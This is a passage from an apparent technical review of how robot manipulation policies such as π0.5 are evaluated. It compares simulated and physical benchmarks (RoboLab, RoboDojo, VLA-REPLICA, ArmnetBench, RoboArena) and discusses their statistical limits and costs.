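where θ is how far the camera has moved. If every θ is equally likely beforehand, the curve on the left has the same shape as the success rate. A neural network estimates the curve from the episodes, which is useful when several properties vary at once.

For all the policies tested, successes were most common when the wrist camera was close to its normal position, while the outside camera could be moved farther with less effect. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of episodes with the outside camera moved and 60% with the wrist camera moved. The same method showed that success was most likely with objects a little over half a metre from the robot's base, probably because of the arm's reach.

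In LIBERO-RIG, moving the scene camera did more harm than moving the wrist camera. One possible reason *RoboLab* found otherwise is that the scene cameras in DROID's recordings stood in many different places, so the policies had already learned to cope with such changes. But the sizes of the changes also differ, and *RoboLab* measures them by adding metres and radians together, so a 10 cm shift counts as much as a 5.7-degree turn. Only physical trials with displaced cameras could show which result applies to real DROID robots.

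The curves can also mislead because they leave out how often a policy succeeds. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time with a small displacement and 20% with a large one, and another succeeds 8% and 2% of the time, their curves are identical. *RoboLab* describes the policies as robust to lighting, with 90–100% success. The table of success rates confirms this for π0.5, but π0 succeeded in 70% of episodes in dim light, 7% with altered light colours, and none with strong shadows or overexposure.

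### RoboDojo's two leaderboards

RoboDojo, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones. Chen and colleagues state that the tasks are not matched pairs. The physical tasks use three two-armed robots, only one of which appears in the simulator, and the policies learn from separate physical demonstrations. The comparison can therefore show whether generally good policies do well in both settings, but not whether simulated results predict success on a given physical task.

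Ten policies have results on both leaderboards. Each policy had 180 physical trials, ten per task, and most had 6,300 simulated episodes across three training runs. Three people scored each physical trial without knowing which policy was used, and they gave credit for partial progress.

| Policy | Simulated score (rank) | Physical score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 (1) | 22.9 (1) |
| X-VLA | 10.1 (2) | 7.6 (5) |
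| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 (3) | 7.9 (4) |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 (4) | 4.1 (8) |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 (5) | 9.0 (3) |
| π0 | 3.5 (6) | 5.8 (7) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.9 (7) | 5.9 (6) |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 (8) | 12.0 (2) |
| DM0 | 0.5 (9) | 0.0 (10) |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 (10) | 1.6 (9) |

The Spearman correlation between these rankings is 0.58, which is not statistically significant with ten policies (p ≈ 0.08). The best policy and the two worst stand out in both simulated and physical trials, but the simulator poorly predicts the order of the other seven.

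InternVLA-A1 moves the most, from eighth to second. It completed 13 of its 180 physical trials, and 11 of those successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. It could have ranked much lower on a different set of 18 tasks. Repeating the trials would not reveal this sensitivity to task choice. When Chen and colleagues ran three policies through the physical benchmark three times, overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points.

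Human experts controlling the robots remotely succeeded in 76% of simulated episodes and all the physical trials. This is a reason not to treat simulated success rates as physical ones, though it doesn't prove that the simulator adds difficulty, because the tasks differ.

RoboDojo also applies its perturbations only in simulation. On 12 tasks, randomizing the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects cut π0.5's score from 20.9 to 5.8. The physical leaderboard doesn't compare scores with and without these changes, so it can't show whether π0.5 would lose as much on the real robots.

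### A physical test that others can rebuild

Another approach leaves out the simulator and standardises the physical test. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test station that costs about $1,050, with a small SO-101 arm, two cameras, a set of everyday objects and a photographer's light box to keep the lighting constant. A printed marker and a reference image help the user position the cameras. Before each episode, the user lays a picture of the correct starting scene over the live video and moves the objects until they line up.

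The motors' zero positions vary from one cheap arm to another, so the same motor command can produce different poses. Each user therefore holds the arm in a standard L shape, records the motor readings there and at each joint's limits, and uses these readings to convert the policy's joint angles into commands for that arm.

To test the design, someone with no experience of the benchmark built a second station at another location. Huang and colleagues ran four policies on both stations, with five attempts at each of eight tasks. Three of the tasks used colours or shapes that weren't in the policies' training data.

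| Policy | Successes at first site (of 40) | Successes at second site (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 29 | 27 |
| π0 | 24 | 21 |
| SmolVLA | 19 | 19 |
| ACT | 10 | 11 |

The order is the same at both sites, and the totals are 82 and 78 successes in 160 attempts each. The difference of 2.5 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the sites could still differ by enough to matter in a close comparison. Huang and colleagues also chose the tasks with the highest success rates at the first site. This makes sense for checking a station, since a policy that always fails would fail anywhere, but it means the second site would likely score slightly lower even if the two were equivalent. Repeating the perturbed success rates on three tasks is encouraging, but three tasks are far too few to compare how much each policy's success rate fell under perturbation.

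*ArmnetBench v0.1*, a 2026 benchmark that uses the same type of arm, has more trials but no such test of a second site. It ran seven policies on 12 tasks, with about 30 attempts at each, on three stations that cost $359 or $477 each. It used only one station for each task, so the results can't show whether identical stations give the same results. Each attempt took about ten seconds of an operator's active time.

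The uncontrolled factors listed in *ArmnetBench v0.1* are a good guide to what a physical benchmark has to control. Operators didn't record where they put the objects, so nobody can pair the episodes. A carton and some velcro wore out during testing. One station's front camera was misaligned for six of the seven policies, and *ArmnetBench v0.1* acknowledges that this could have lowered their scores. π0.5 and π0 take the top two places in both this benchmark and *VLA-REPLICA*, but ACT and SmolVLA are in the opposite order.

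### Blind comparisons across laboratories

RoboArena allows for differences between laboratories. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies on it without knowing their names, and judges which did better. *ArmnetBench v0.1* explains that RoboArena relies on preferences because success rates from different sites aren't comparable.

Suppose policy P succeeds in 90% of attempts in an easy laboratory and 40% in a hard one, while Q succeeds in 80% and 30%. If the easy laboratory runs most of Q's attempts and the hard one runs most of P's, Q can have the higher overall success rate even though P is better in both laboratories. Testing the two policies side by side in each laboratory avoids this, because the laboratory's difficulty then affects both.

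Elo ratings combine many such comparisons, even between policies that never met. On the usual scale, a policy rated D points above another has an expected share of wins of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. A rating doesn't reveal how often a policy succeeds, since the winner of a comparison may also have failed. It also can't isolate a cause. RoboArena's rooms, cameras and lighting vary naturally, which is good for testing overall ability, but they all vary together. If a policy loses more often in one laboratory, the lamp, the table or the evaluator's taste in tasks could be responsible.

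### What each approach controls and costs

| Approach | What it controls | Cost | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | The scene and each perturbation, with the same checkpoint in both settings | Modelling every scene by hand; episodes then run about seven times as fast as physical ones | Whether losses have the right size |
| COLOSSEUM's physical tasks | Object shapes and named perturbations | Printing, new demonstrations and changes by hand | How a particular checkpoint will behave |
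| *RoboLab* | The simulated scene and each perturbation | New scenes in minutes | Whether its camera and lighting results hold physically |
| RoboDojo's physical tasks | Lighting, cameras, layouts and scoring | 3.4 hours for one policy's 180 trials, on a specialised station | Whether simulated losses recur physically |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | Lighting, cameras and starting scenes | About $1,050 per site, plus people to reset scenes | Small differences between sites |
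| RoboArena | Differences between laboratories, by comparing policies side by side | Robots and evaluators at seven institutions | Success rates and the effect of any one factor |

The most direct test of simulated robustness would run the same checkpoints through the same perturbations in simulation and on physical robots, with enough physical trials to measure each drop in success rate. Testing five policies under ten perturbations and a nominal condition, with 50 attempts at each combination, would require 2,750 physical trials. At the pace of RoboDojo's station, they would take about 51 hours, plus the time to set up each change. If a policy's success rate fell from 80% to 50%, the margin of error for the drop would be about 18 points. That is small enough to confirm that a moved camera is a serious problem, but too large to check a predicted loss of five points.
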